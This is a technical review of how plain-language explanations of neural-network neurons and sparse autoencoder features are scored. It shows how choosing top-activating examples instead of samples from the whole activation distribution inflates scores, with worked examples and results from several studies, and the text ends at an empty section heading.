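# Top-activating examples and the full activation distribution in scoring feature explanations

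## Features, their activations and how an explanation is scored

A feature explanation is a short, plain-language description of what makes one small part of a neural network active. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, now produce millions of these explanations, mostly with the help of language models. They score each one by how well it predicts when that part of the network is active. The score depends on which inputs are used in the test. Many tests rely on top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset that produce the highest activity. These are easy to find and usually easy to describe, but they show only a small part of what a feature does, so an explanation that fits them well can still be a poor description of how the feature responds to other inputs.

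### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, one layer after another. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers, called its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to that token. To compute it, the neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Neurons in a vision model do the same with images.

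Some neurons respond to one recognisable kind of input, but many, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated kinds. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

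Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a small second network trained on the activations of the first. If $x$ is the list of activations that the model produces on one token, the SAE approximates it as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and $b$ is a constant. The directions are the SAE's features, and the number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the SAE computes it as

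$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

with learned weights $w_i$ and a learned offset $c_i$. Anything below the threshold comes out as exactly zero. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty that grows with the activations, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each $x$ from a handful of features and leave all the others at zero.

"Feature" can thus mean either a neuron or an SAE direction. Neurons are part of the model itself, while SAE features come from a separate training run. Researchers choose the number of SAE features, called the dictionary width, before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer with 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

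A feature's activation distribution is the collection of its activations over a whole dataset, and for a typical SAE feature nearly all of them are zero. In each of the three Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the smallest dictionary, this means the average feature was active on fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is usually between one in a thousand and one in a million, though some features are far denser. Among nonzero activations, weak ones are more common than strong ones.

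Templeton and colleagues named one Claude feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge. Someone who saw only the top twenty passages would have no reason to doubt that label, but the feature also activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A 2024 forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected to the name. It estimated by eye from the published graph that the label describes the feature well only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total, and that the text at the median activation has nothing to do with the bridge. This estimate covers only one feature and doesn't show whether the weak activations have much effect inside the model.

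### Writing a label and scoring it

Researchers now seldom write these labels by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the automated routine in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active. Then, for each feature, they gave a language model, called the explainer, 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and asked it what the passages had in common. Its answer was the label. Finally, they gave the label to a scorer, another language model call with no access to the feature, and asked it which of a new set of passages would activate the feature.

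One of their features was active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer labeled it, roughly, as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Using only that label, the scorer had to classify further passages, including a fragment about frozen pizzas and snacks, as activating or non-activating. If it classifies them correctly, the label gets a high score. Other versions of the test require more from the scorer, such as a predicted activation for every token, which the researchers then correlate with the true values.

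The test passages have to be new, because a label could otherwise score well by describing quirks of the passages it was based on. For this reason, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) asks for separate datasets for writing and scoring labels. But new passages can still be similar to the old ones. If the explainer gets the twenty strongest passages and the scorer gets the next twenty, no passage is reused, and the test still covers only the top of the distribution.

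So researchers choose examples twice, once to write the label and once to score it, and the two sets need not match. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the routine in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 text excerpts through the model and wrote each label from the 20 that activated the neuron most. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the scores came from ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Later groups drew both sets from a wider range of examples.

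| Study | Unit | Examples for writing the label | Examples for scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons | 20 strongest | 5 strongest, 5 random |
| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons and SAE features | 49: 10 from the top band of activation, 2 from each of 12 other bands, 5 random, 10 with the top tokens in other contexts | 60: 6 from the top band, 2 from each of 12 other bands, 10 random, 20 top tokens out of context |
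| Paulo and colleagues | Mainly SAE features | Usually 40; they compared top examples, random activating examples and an even spread over the distribution | 100 activating, 10 from each tenth of the activations; 100 non-activating |

Paulo and colleagues held the scoring examples fixed and varied the examples used to write the labels, which isolated the effect of the writing examples. Labels written from top-activating examples were concise and specific but failed to capture the rest of the distribution. Labels written from the whole distribution were sometimes too broad to mean much. The researchers add that if they had scored only on the most activating examples, they would not have seen that the first kind of label missed the rest of the distribution.

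### Recall and precision

A label can be too narrow or too broad, and it takes two numbers to tell these errors apart. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this with six animal photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron is active on the pets, which are the two dogs and the cat.

The recall of an explanation is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation. "Dog" fits two of the three activating photographs, so its recall is 0.67. The precision of an explanation is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the feature. Both dogs activate the neuron, so "dog" has a precision of 1. "Animal" has a recall of 1, since all three activating photographs show animals, but only three of the six animals activate the neuron, so its precision is 0.5. "Pet" scores 1 on both. Both measures are needed to identify "pet" as the right explanation,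 because "animal" has the same recall and "dog" has the same precision.

Suppose the neuron activates strongly on the two dogs and weakly on the cat. A rater who looks only at the two top-activating photographs will say that "dog" fits both. The label's recall is 1 on the inputs the rater saw and 0.67 on all the inputs that activate the neuron. The same rater would also accept "animal", because they don't see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. Testing on only top examples therefore omits both the weaker activations and the inputs that fit the label without activating the feature.

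Many papers use the words *specificity* and *sensitivity*, but in opposite senses. A detector's sensitivity is ordinarily the share of true cases it catches, but either the label or the feature can count as the detector. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a detector of the feature's activity, so a label's sensitivity is the share of activating passages it catches (its recall), and its specificity is how well it rejects passages that do not activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of a concept, such as Arabic script. For them, a feature has high sensitivity if it is usually on when the concept is present (the label's precision) and high specificity if the concept is usually present when the feature is on (the label's recall). The share of activating inputs that fit the label is therefore called sensitivity in one paper and specificity in the other.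 *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses sensitivity in Bricken and colleagues' sense, to mean how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to its known activating examples. Recall and precision are safer terms, provided they always refer to the label.

### How top examples became the standard

The use of top-activating examples began in vision research. It is hard to tell what a neuron in an image classifier represents by inspecting the neuron itself, but the dozen photographs that activate it most strongly often have something visible in common. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng trace the corresponding evaluation method to work from 2015 and 2017, in which researchers showed crowdworkers a neuron's most activating images and asked whether a label described them. In the terms above, this measures recall, and only on the top slice. Automated labelling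 relied on the same kind of images. MILAN, a system from 2022, trained a small network to describe them. Some methods used more of the activation range. Clustered Compositional Explanations, for example, splits the range into five parts and writes a separate explanation for each.

Evaluators have kept relying on top-activating examples because checking the full dataset is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people check a single explanation against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. Checking a page of top images costs almost nothing by comparison. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 version of that work, still describes crowdsourced evaluations as typically covering only the highest-activating inputs.

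In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score the labels. They had practical reasons for relying on top examples. Atkinson and Feucht recount that labels written from strongly activating text worked better than labels written from random text, and random test excerpts often contained hardly any activation to predict. Polysemantic neurons were another reason. No short label fits all the activity of a neuron that responds to several unrelated subjects, but a test weighted towards the top activations at least shows whether the method could work on cleaner units. Even so, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI explained as accounting for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". That qualifier is accurate,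 but readers can easily miss it when a database shows only the label and its score.

Huang and colleagues directly tested the labels of 300 of these high-scoring neurons. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing the concept in each label, to see whether the neuron was active on it, and they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, to see whether the label fitted. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. These figures are not on the same scale as the original score, which is a correlation that takes the strength of activations into account. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however faint, which makes the comparison a little harsh on the labels. Still, on average, half of the text that activated a neuron did not fit its label, even though these labels ranked among the best in the collection.

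It is unclear how far scores on top examples overstate what an explanation captures. Bricken and colleagues had noticed the problem in their group's earlier work. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single subject when one inspects only the top examples, but other subjects appear at lower activations. SAE features might have the same problem in a milder form, or mostly not have it.

It is also unclear whether the overstatement grows with model size. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its technique worked poorly for larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain, and Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. But falling scores don't show that the overstatement is growing, because a label that scores badly on top examples misleads nobody. The concern is that scores on top examples could hold up while the fit to the remaining activations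 gets worse, which could happen if larger models have more features with broad, dense activity. Comparisons between dictionaries cannot settle this by themselves, since the 1-million-feature and 34-million-feature dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues both describe the same model.

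## How the choice of test examples changes a score

A label's score can stay high while its fit to the weaker activations gets worse, because the score depends on the rule for picking test inputs as well as on a standard statistical formula for comparing predictions with activations. Research groups use different rules, and the same label can score near-perfectly under one rule and close to chance under another.

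### Correlation and balanced accuracy

In simulation scoring, a language model reads the label and predicts an activation $\hat a_i$ for every token $i$ in the test passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_i$, over all the test tokens together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

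A bar marks an average over the test tokens. The correlation $r$ is 1 if the predictions increase exactly linearly with the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant leaves $r$ unchanged. Large activations can affect $r$ much more than small ones, because the formula uses squared deviations from the average. For a feature that is inactive on most tokens, the average is close to zero, so a token with activation 10 adds about a hundred times as much to the variance as a token with activation 1.

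Detection and fuzzing need only a yes or no for each passage. The usual measure for them is balanced accuracy, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, defines as the average of two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{silent}]\big)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of activating passages and the share of silent passages that the scorer judges correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. The first rate is the label's recall, which depends on which activating passages the researchers sampled. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), instead uses the share of all test passages that the scorer judges correctly, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). This score also depends on the mix of active and silent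 passages in the test. If 99 of every 100 passages were silent, a scorer that always answered no would get 0.99, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

Yes-or-no scoring treats weak and strong activations alike. Paulo and colleagues chose it deliberately, arguing that SAE features are inactive on so much text that knowing when a feature is active should account for most of its variance. Their two tests, fuzzing and detection, catch different mistakes. A label that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing, which marks tokens for the scorer, and worse on detection, which uses unmarked passages.

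### Random-only and top-and-random scoring

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues scored SAE features on the same mix of five strongly activating and five random fragments that Bills and colleagues had used for neurons. Each fragment was 64 tokens long, so each score was based on only 640 tokens. GPT-4 wrote the labels and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations.

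Top-and-random scoring uses an even mix of top-activating and random fragments. Random-only scoring leaves out the top-activating ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider random fragments the better test if there are enough of them, but a few hundred random tokens will usually contain no strong activation unless the feature is common. With almost no activation to compare, the correlation varies widely from sample to sample. Simulating hundreds of passages per feature would fix this but take a lot of compute, so researchers oversample the top-activating fragments instead. Paulo and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce variance with little compute that introduces bias.

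Cunningham and colleagues drew even their random fragments only from those in which the feature's activation varied, and they skipped any feature with fewer than twenty such fragments. Strongly activating fragments also contain some weakly activating tokens, so a label can cover weak activations near strong ones. For example, one label in their results, which scored 0.57, reads "the number '5'" and adds moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns. But top fragments give the explainer no information about weak activations in other kinds of text.

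According to Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bills and colleagues thought that random-only scoring reflects how well the label describes the neuron on ordinary text, but that a small sample may lack both high true activations and high predicted ones. They thought that top-and-random scoring guarantees high true activations, but penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, so it tends to accept labels that are too broad.

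EleutherAI, a research group that builds open interpretability tools, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it makes wrong predictions only on passages that use "stop" in some other way, and five random fragments will seldom include one. A top-and-random test will reveal that the label "stop after don't" is too narrow only if some of the strongest passages contain "won't stop".

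Cunningham and colleagues found random-only scores "significantly smaller" than top-and-random scores, as Bills and colleagues had before them. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives Cunningham and colleagues tried, especially in early layers. Small random samples miss the rare strong activations, so random-only scores probably understate the correlation over all text. The gap between the two scores is therefore not a clean measure of how much top-and-random scoring overstates a label's accuracy.

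Atkinson and Feucht report that even top-and-random scores averaged only 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions that would score well. They adjusted each direction to raise its correlation with the simulated activations, and reached an average score of 0.718. This shows that the layer contains directions whose strong activations fit a short label. Because the search optimised the top-and-random score itself, it gives much less evidence about those directions' weaker activations elsewhere.

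Mixing top and random passages also makes part of the correlation easy to earn. Chen took 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with their published test passages, on which GPT-4's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true ones. Predicting each passage's true mean activation for all its tokens, with no information about which tokens were active, gave 0.288. Predicting 1 throughout the five top passages and 0 everywhere else gave 0.227. GPT-4 did not know which passages were the top ones, so it had no such shortcut. But the comparison shows how much credit is available for telling strong passages from ordinary ones. Chen separates this credit from token-level skill with an identity:

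$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passage means. $B$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. When Chen ran a newer scorer called Jev on the same labels, the average correlation rose to 0.197, and about three quarters of the gain came from the between-passage term. A label deserves credit for identifying the subject of the top passages, but a reader can't tell from a single pooled number how much of the score came from that.

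*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still mixes top and random fragments evenly by default.

### Intervals, deciles and importance weights

Two other rules spread the activating examples over the whole range. In interval sampling, researchers divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into equally wide bands and draw the same number of examples from each. In decile sampling, they rank the activating examples by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and draw the same number from each. The two rules select very different examples for a typical SAE feature, because weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones and nine of the ten deciles may lie in the lowest band. Interval sampling is therefore far more likely to select a given strong example than a given weak one, whereas decile sampling gives every example the same chance.

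Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from different bands of activation strength. According to Bai and Ma, Bricken's team did this because a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so a wide range of activations tests whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. This aim is narrower than finding out what the weak activations have in common.

Readers can't always tell from a paper how its test examples were chosen. Bai and Ma "evenly divide the activation range into 11 quantiles", which by their description are bands of equal width. Neuronpedia, a public database of features and their labels, uses activating passages in its fuzzing test that are described as coming from different quantiles of the full distribution, which normally means groups with equal numbers of passages. The term "detection" also covers different selections of passages. Paulo and colleagues draw the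 activating passages from all ten deciles, while van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, set top-activating passages against random ones.

The sampling rule also determines which tokens within a passage are tested. Chen reconstructed the code behind Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests and found that, in an activating passage, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. Weaker tokens go untested, whichever quantile the passage came from.

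The same code placed more marks in silent passages than in activating ones, averaging 3.6 against 1.9 for GPT-2 features. A rule based on the number of marks in the silent passages, without the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the label. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance. The accuracy of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun changed by only 0.001, so it apparently had not relied on the marks. A high score on the original items was still weak evidence for the label, because counting marks could produce an equally high score without it.

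Importance weighting lets researchers oversample strong activations and correct for it afterwards. Bricken and colleagues describe the correction in an appendix. Each sampled token gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{share of all tokens that fall in its band}}{\text{share of sampled tokens that fall in its band}}$$

and every sum and average in the correlation formula becomes a weighted one. The result estimates the correlation over the whole dataset from a small sample that still contains enough strong activations. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same idea to choose which images human raters should label, which cuts the labelling cost by a factor of about 13.

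### A worked example

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000,000 tokens, a feature has an activation of 10 on the 1,000 tokens that concern a concept C. Its activation is 1 on another 9,000 tokens, which are unrelated to C or to each other, and 0 on the remaining 990,000. The feature's label is "C", and the scorer applies it perfectly, answering yes on the 1,000 C tokens and no on all others.

The scorer never labels a silent token as activating, so the second rate in the balanced accuracy is always 1. The first rate depends on which activating tokens are in the test. With top examples, it is also 1, and the score is 1.00. With interval sampling, only two bands contain any tokens, so half the activating examples are C tokens and the score is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. With decile sampling, each decile holds 1,000 of the 10,000 activations. The C tokens fill only the top decile, so they make up a tenth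 of the activating examples and the score is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55.

For a yes-or-no prediction, the correlation formula reduces to

$$r = \frac{\mu_C-\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

where $p$ is the share of test tokens that concern C, $\mu_C$ is the average activation on them, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation over all test tokens. Over the whole dataset, $p$ is 0.001, $\mu_C$ is 10, $\mu$ is 0.019 and $\sigma$ is 0.330, which gives 0.96. In a sample made up half of top tokens and half of random ones, $r$ is above 0.999.

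Suppose there are 300,000 weak tokens instead of 9,000, and everything else stays the same. The feature is then active on 30% of the text, and almost none of that activity is related to C.

| Measure for the label "C" | 9,000 weak tokens | 300,000 weak tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, top examples against silent ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, interval sampling | 0.75 | 0.75 |
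| Balanced accuracy, decile sampling | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Correlation, half top and half random tokens | above 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Correlation, all tokens | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Share of activating tokens that concern C | 10% | 0.3% |
| Share of summed activation that falls on C | 53% | 3% |

The top-based scores barely change, even though the label now describes almost none of the feature's summed activation, down from about half. The interval score doesn't change because it doesn't depend on how many tokens are in each band. Only the decile score and the correlation over all tokens fall, and the decile score had little room to fall because it was already close to chance.

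Even when correlation is computed over all tokens, including 9,000 weak ones, it is 0.96 for a label that fits one activating token in ten. This is because the C tokens contribute 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 to the sum of squared activations, while the weak tokens contribute 9,000. Weak activations have a large effect on this score only when there are enough of them to offset the squared ratio of strong to weak activation.

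Balanced accuracy and correlation can even rank labels in opposite orders. A predictor that identifies exactly which tokens activate the feature, but not how strongly, has a balanced accuracy of 1.00 under every sampling rule. With 9,000 weak tokens, its correlation over all tokens is only 0.57, compared with 0.96 for "C". Paulo and colleagues' argument that on-or-off knowledge captures most of the variance therefore holds when a feature's nonzero activations are of similar size, but not for this feature with 9,000 weak tokens. With 300,000 weak tokens, the on-or-off predictor has the higher correlation, at 0.86 against 0.56 for "C".

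The example also shows why random-only scoring is noisy. A sample of 320 independently drawn tokens, the number in five 64-token excerpts, would have a 73% chance of containing no C token. The label's predictions would then all be zero, and the correlation would be undefined. Importance weighting helps with this, but it can make the score very sensitive to a single error. If 100 sampled tokens represent the 990,000 silent ones, each has a weight of 9,900, and one false positive among them would lower the estimated correlation from 0.96 to about 0.29.

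Real features activate at many different strengths, and the examples that activate a feature weakly are often related to those that activate it strongly. A label that fits the top-activating examples will therefore usually fit some of the weaker ones.

### The effect on real features

Bai and Ma scored the same models' neurons under three rules. For a 12-layer model built like GPT-2, the average correlation was 0.027 with OpenAI's random-only scoring, 0.063 with OpenAI's top-and-random scoring and 0.087 with a version of Bricken and colleagues' interval rule. On small models, SAE features scored clearly better than the GPT-2 neurons they came from under the interval rule, but no better under the two OpenAI rules.

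Sampling is probably not the only cause, because the interval version used 8-token excerpts and the OpenAI versions used 64-token ones. Bai and Ma themselves point to excerpt length, because short excerpts make sparse activity easier to predict. In a different test, Chen separated the effect of length from that of position. Jev's correlation was 0.084 higher on 17-token windows than on 64-token windows, while centring the window on the strongest token made almost no difference. Two groups could therefore sample activations the same way and still get different scores because their excerpts differed in length.

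Even when the rule for choosing test examples is fixed, scores depend heavily on which examples are drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 SAE features per experiment on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and repeated the scoring with new random draws of activating examples. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten features that scored best on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance. Rewording the labels while keeping the test examples fixed changed the simulation scores far less, so most of this noise comes from the examples.

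Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual features, so an average over hundreds of features can support a comparison that a single label's score cannot. But a steady average can still be biased. If all the test examples come from the top of the distribution, the average leaves out the weak activations.

### Matching the weighting to the use

Scoring on "the full distribution" can therefore mean different things. Decile sampling weights every activation equally, interval sampling weights every band of activation strength equally, and correlation over all tokens weights each activation roughly by its square. The right choice depends on how the label will be used.

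If an engineer used the feature as an alarm for C that goes off above an activation of 5, every alarm would be correct in both versions of the example, because the weak tokens would never set it off. The right test for this use draws examples from above the threshold, in proportion to how often they occur in real text, and checks for passages about C that fail to set off the alarm.

A researcher who lists the active features on a particular token to work out what the model is representing there will mostly see weak activations, because most activations are weak. With 9,000 weak tokens, the label "C" would mislead this researcher nine times out of ten. Decile sampling measures that risk directly and is safer for any database whose users will look up labels without checking activation strength.

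Measuring how much of a model's internal activity the labels account for requires weighting each activation by its size. The share of summed activation weights activations in proportion to their size, while an importance-weighted correlation gives strong activations even more weight. Neither is the right measure of importance to the model if an activation's effect on the output doesn't grow with its size, and only experiments on the model can show whether it does.

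Comparisons between models need a score that changes when features become denser. In the example, one feature is active on 1% of tokens and the other on 30%, but neither the top-based scores nor the interval score would show this difference. If larger models had more dense features, those scores would not show the change. Decile scores reported with each feature's density would show it, as would a correlation over all tokens if the sample is large enough to limit noise.

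## Automated scoring across the whole activation range

Decile scoring needs many activating examples for every feature, so it became practical only once researchers had cheap tests. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, would cost about $590 with detection, about $680 with fuzzing, and at least $3,600 with simulation. With the cheaper tests, they could cover each feature's whole activation distribution and measure how much a label's accuracy depends on the examples the explainer saw.

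### Changing the examples shown to the explainer

They tested more than 500 features from an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the labels. Only the 40 passages shown to the explainer varied. Every test used ten activating passages from each decile and 100 passages that did not activate the feature. The table gives the median score over all the features tested.

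| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels from the strongest examples scored lower than labels from the decile sample, by 0.04 in fuzzing and 0.02 in detection. These gaps are small, about the same size as the 0.03 drop in the median on each test when the explainer saw 10 passages instead of 40. Scores differed far more between features than between sampling methods. With the decile sample, the middle half of the features ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 in fuzzing.

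Embedding scores reverse the ranking and favour labels written from the strongest examples. A small language model converts the label and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the probability that a random activating passage is more similar to the label than a random non-activating one. Paulo and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Labels from top examples tend to be short and concrete, which may make them better search queries even when they miss part of the feature's activity. Embedding scores also agreed least with human raters, who judged how well 81 labels fitted individual passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.59 with detection and 0.32 with embedding scores. The reversal is therefore weak evidence for using top examples.

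A small gap in accuracy can hide a larger difference in what the labels cover. Labels from top examples had lower recall but led the scorer to reject more silent passages, and these differences partly cancel in the average. For example, if recall falls by 10 percentage points and accuracy on silent passages rises by 6, average accuracy falls by only 2 points.

The test also made it easier for overly broad labels to score well, because Paulo and colleagues randomly picked the passages that didn't activate the feature. Harder non-activating passages would probably have lowered the scores of the broader labels more than those of the narrower ones, and might have shrunk or even closed the gap.

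### Two features with opposite results

For some features, the choice of examples matters much more than the medians suggest. Paulo and colleagues describe two such features and compare the strongest examples of each with a random sample of activating ones.

One feature in layer 8 is active on words such as "buffer". Given the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, in settings such as chemistry or data processing. Given the random sample, it wrote a broader label that covered buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television show about Buffy. The broader label scored 0.95 in fuzzing and 0.93 in detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. The feature apparently responds to the letters "buff" more than to the idea of a buffer, but the strongest examples were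 consistent with both.

A feature in layer 32 gave the reverse result. Given the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label about food and events involving food, often with leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Given the random sample, it wrote that the active tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description fits almost any English sentence, and its scores of 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection were close to chance.

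The food label, written from the feature's strongest activations, also fitted most of its weaker ones. An accuracy of 0.89 on 200 passages means about 22 errors. Even if the scorer made all of them on the 100 activating passages, it still accepted 78, of which at most ten came from the top decile. The label therefore fitted at least 68 of the 90 weaker examples. These examples shared a pattern that a short label could describe, but the explainer failed to find it in the random sample. So a vague label from a broad sample is poor evidence that a feature's weak activations are unrelated to its strong ones.

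The gaps in both cases are too large to come from chance in the test passages, since an accuracy measured on 200 passages has a standard error of about 0.03. Chance in the writing passages is harder to rule out, because a second random draw of 40 might have made the food pattern obvious. Two chosen cases also can't show how common either outcome is.

### Accuracy on weaker activations

The scores for separate deciles give some indication of how much a test on top examples alone would overstate a label's accuracy. The medians don't, because they compare different labels on the same test. Whether the explainer had seen top examples, random examples or a sample from each decile, the scorer recognised fewer of the weakly activating passages than of the strongly activating ones. The decline was steepest for labels from top examples. A test on the top decile alone would therefore have raised the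 scores of all three kinds of label, and those from top examples most. The overstatement could be large even though the median gap between sampling methods is small, because that gap compares labels that all do worse on weak activations.

Paulo and colleagues plot this decline without giving figures for each decile. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured a similar decline in a larger model. They took 512 features from an SAE trained on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. For each feature, they searched 10 million tokens for the 16 passages that activated it most, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a label from them. They tested the label on 20 new activating passages, five from each of four equally wide bands of activation, and 20 passages that did not activate the feature. Half of the non-activating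 passages were near misses, in which the feature's activity stayed just under the SAE's threshold.

The scorer, also Claude Sonnet 5, accepted 71% of the activating passages but only 37% of those in the weakest band. It correctly rejected 91% of the non-activating passages. If all four bands count equally, acceptance in the upper three must have averaged about 80%, and a test using only strong activations would have produced a similar rate.

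Even the 71% overestimates recall over all activations, because interval sampling over-represents the strong ones. If nine in ten of a feature's activating passages fell in the weakest band, the same acceptance rates would give a recall of roughly 40%.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not compare labels written from top examples with labels written from a spread of corpus passages. Their figures therefore show how poorly labels from top examples fit weak activations, but not how much choosing better examples to write labels from would help. Some weak activations may have no pattern that a short label could express.

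### Strong examples against varied ones

The main purpose of that work was to replace corpus search. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given feature as strongly as possible. For about 30% of the features, the best of eight such texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in the 10-million-token corpus. These texts are therefore a more extreme form of top examples, and they can be used to test whether variety makes up for the narrowness of strong examples.

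For each feature, the trained model wrote 64 texts. The researchers gave the explainer either the 16 strongest texts or 16 selected to differ from one another in wording or in the internal activity they produced.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Detection accuracy | Activating passages accepted | Non-activating passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strongest corpus passages | 0.810 | 71% | 91% |
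| 16 strongest generated texts | 0.680 | 38% | 99% |
| 16 generated texts with varied wording | 0.694 | 40% | 98% |
| 16 generated texts with varied internal activity | 0.690 | 40% | 98% |

Selecting for variety raised detection accuracy by about 0.01. Redrawing the test passages while keeping the same labels from corpus passages changed the score by about the same amount. The groups also cover slightly different sets of features, because Claude refused to label some of them. So the experiment doesn't clearly show that the varied texts produced better labels.

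De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that all 64 texts may illustrate a single facet of a feature, so no selection from them could represent its other facets. Sets of eight generated texts contained an estimated 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for sets of eight corpus passages. Selecting for variety helps only if the pool is varied, and a pool of texts optimised for strong activation may not be.

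A scorer using labels from generated texts rejects almost every non-activating passage but misses most of the activating ones, a sharper form of the trade-off that Paulo and colleagues found. The loss isn't confined to weak activations, since recall was 27 percentage points lower than with labels from corpus passages in the weakest band and 29 points lower in the strongest. Activation strength probably isn't the only cause. The explainer had about half as much text to read when the texts were generated, and the test passages came from ordinary web text, as the corpus passages did.

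### Predicting the strength of an activation

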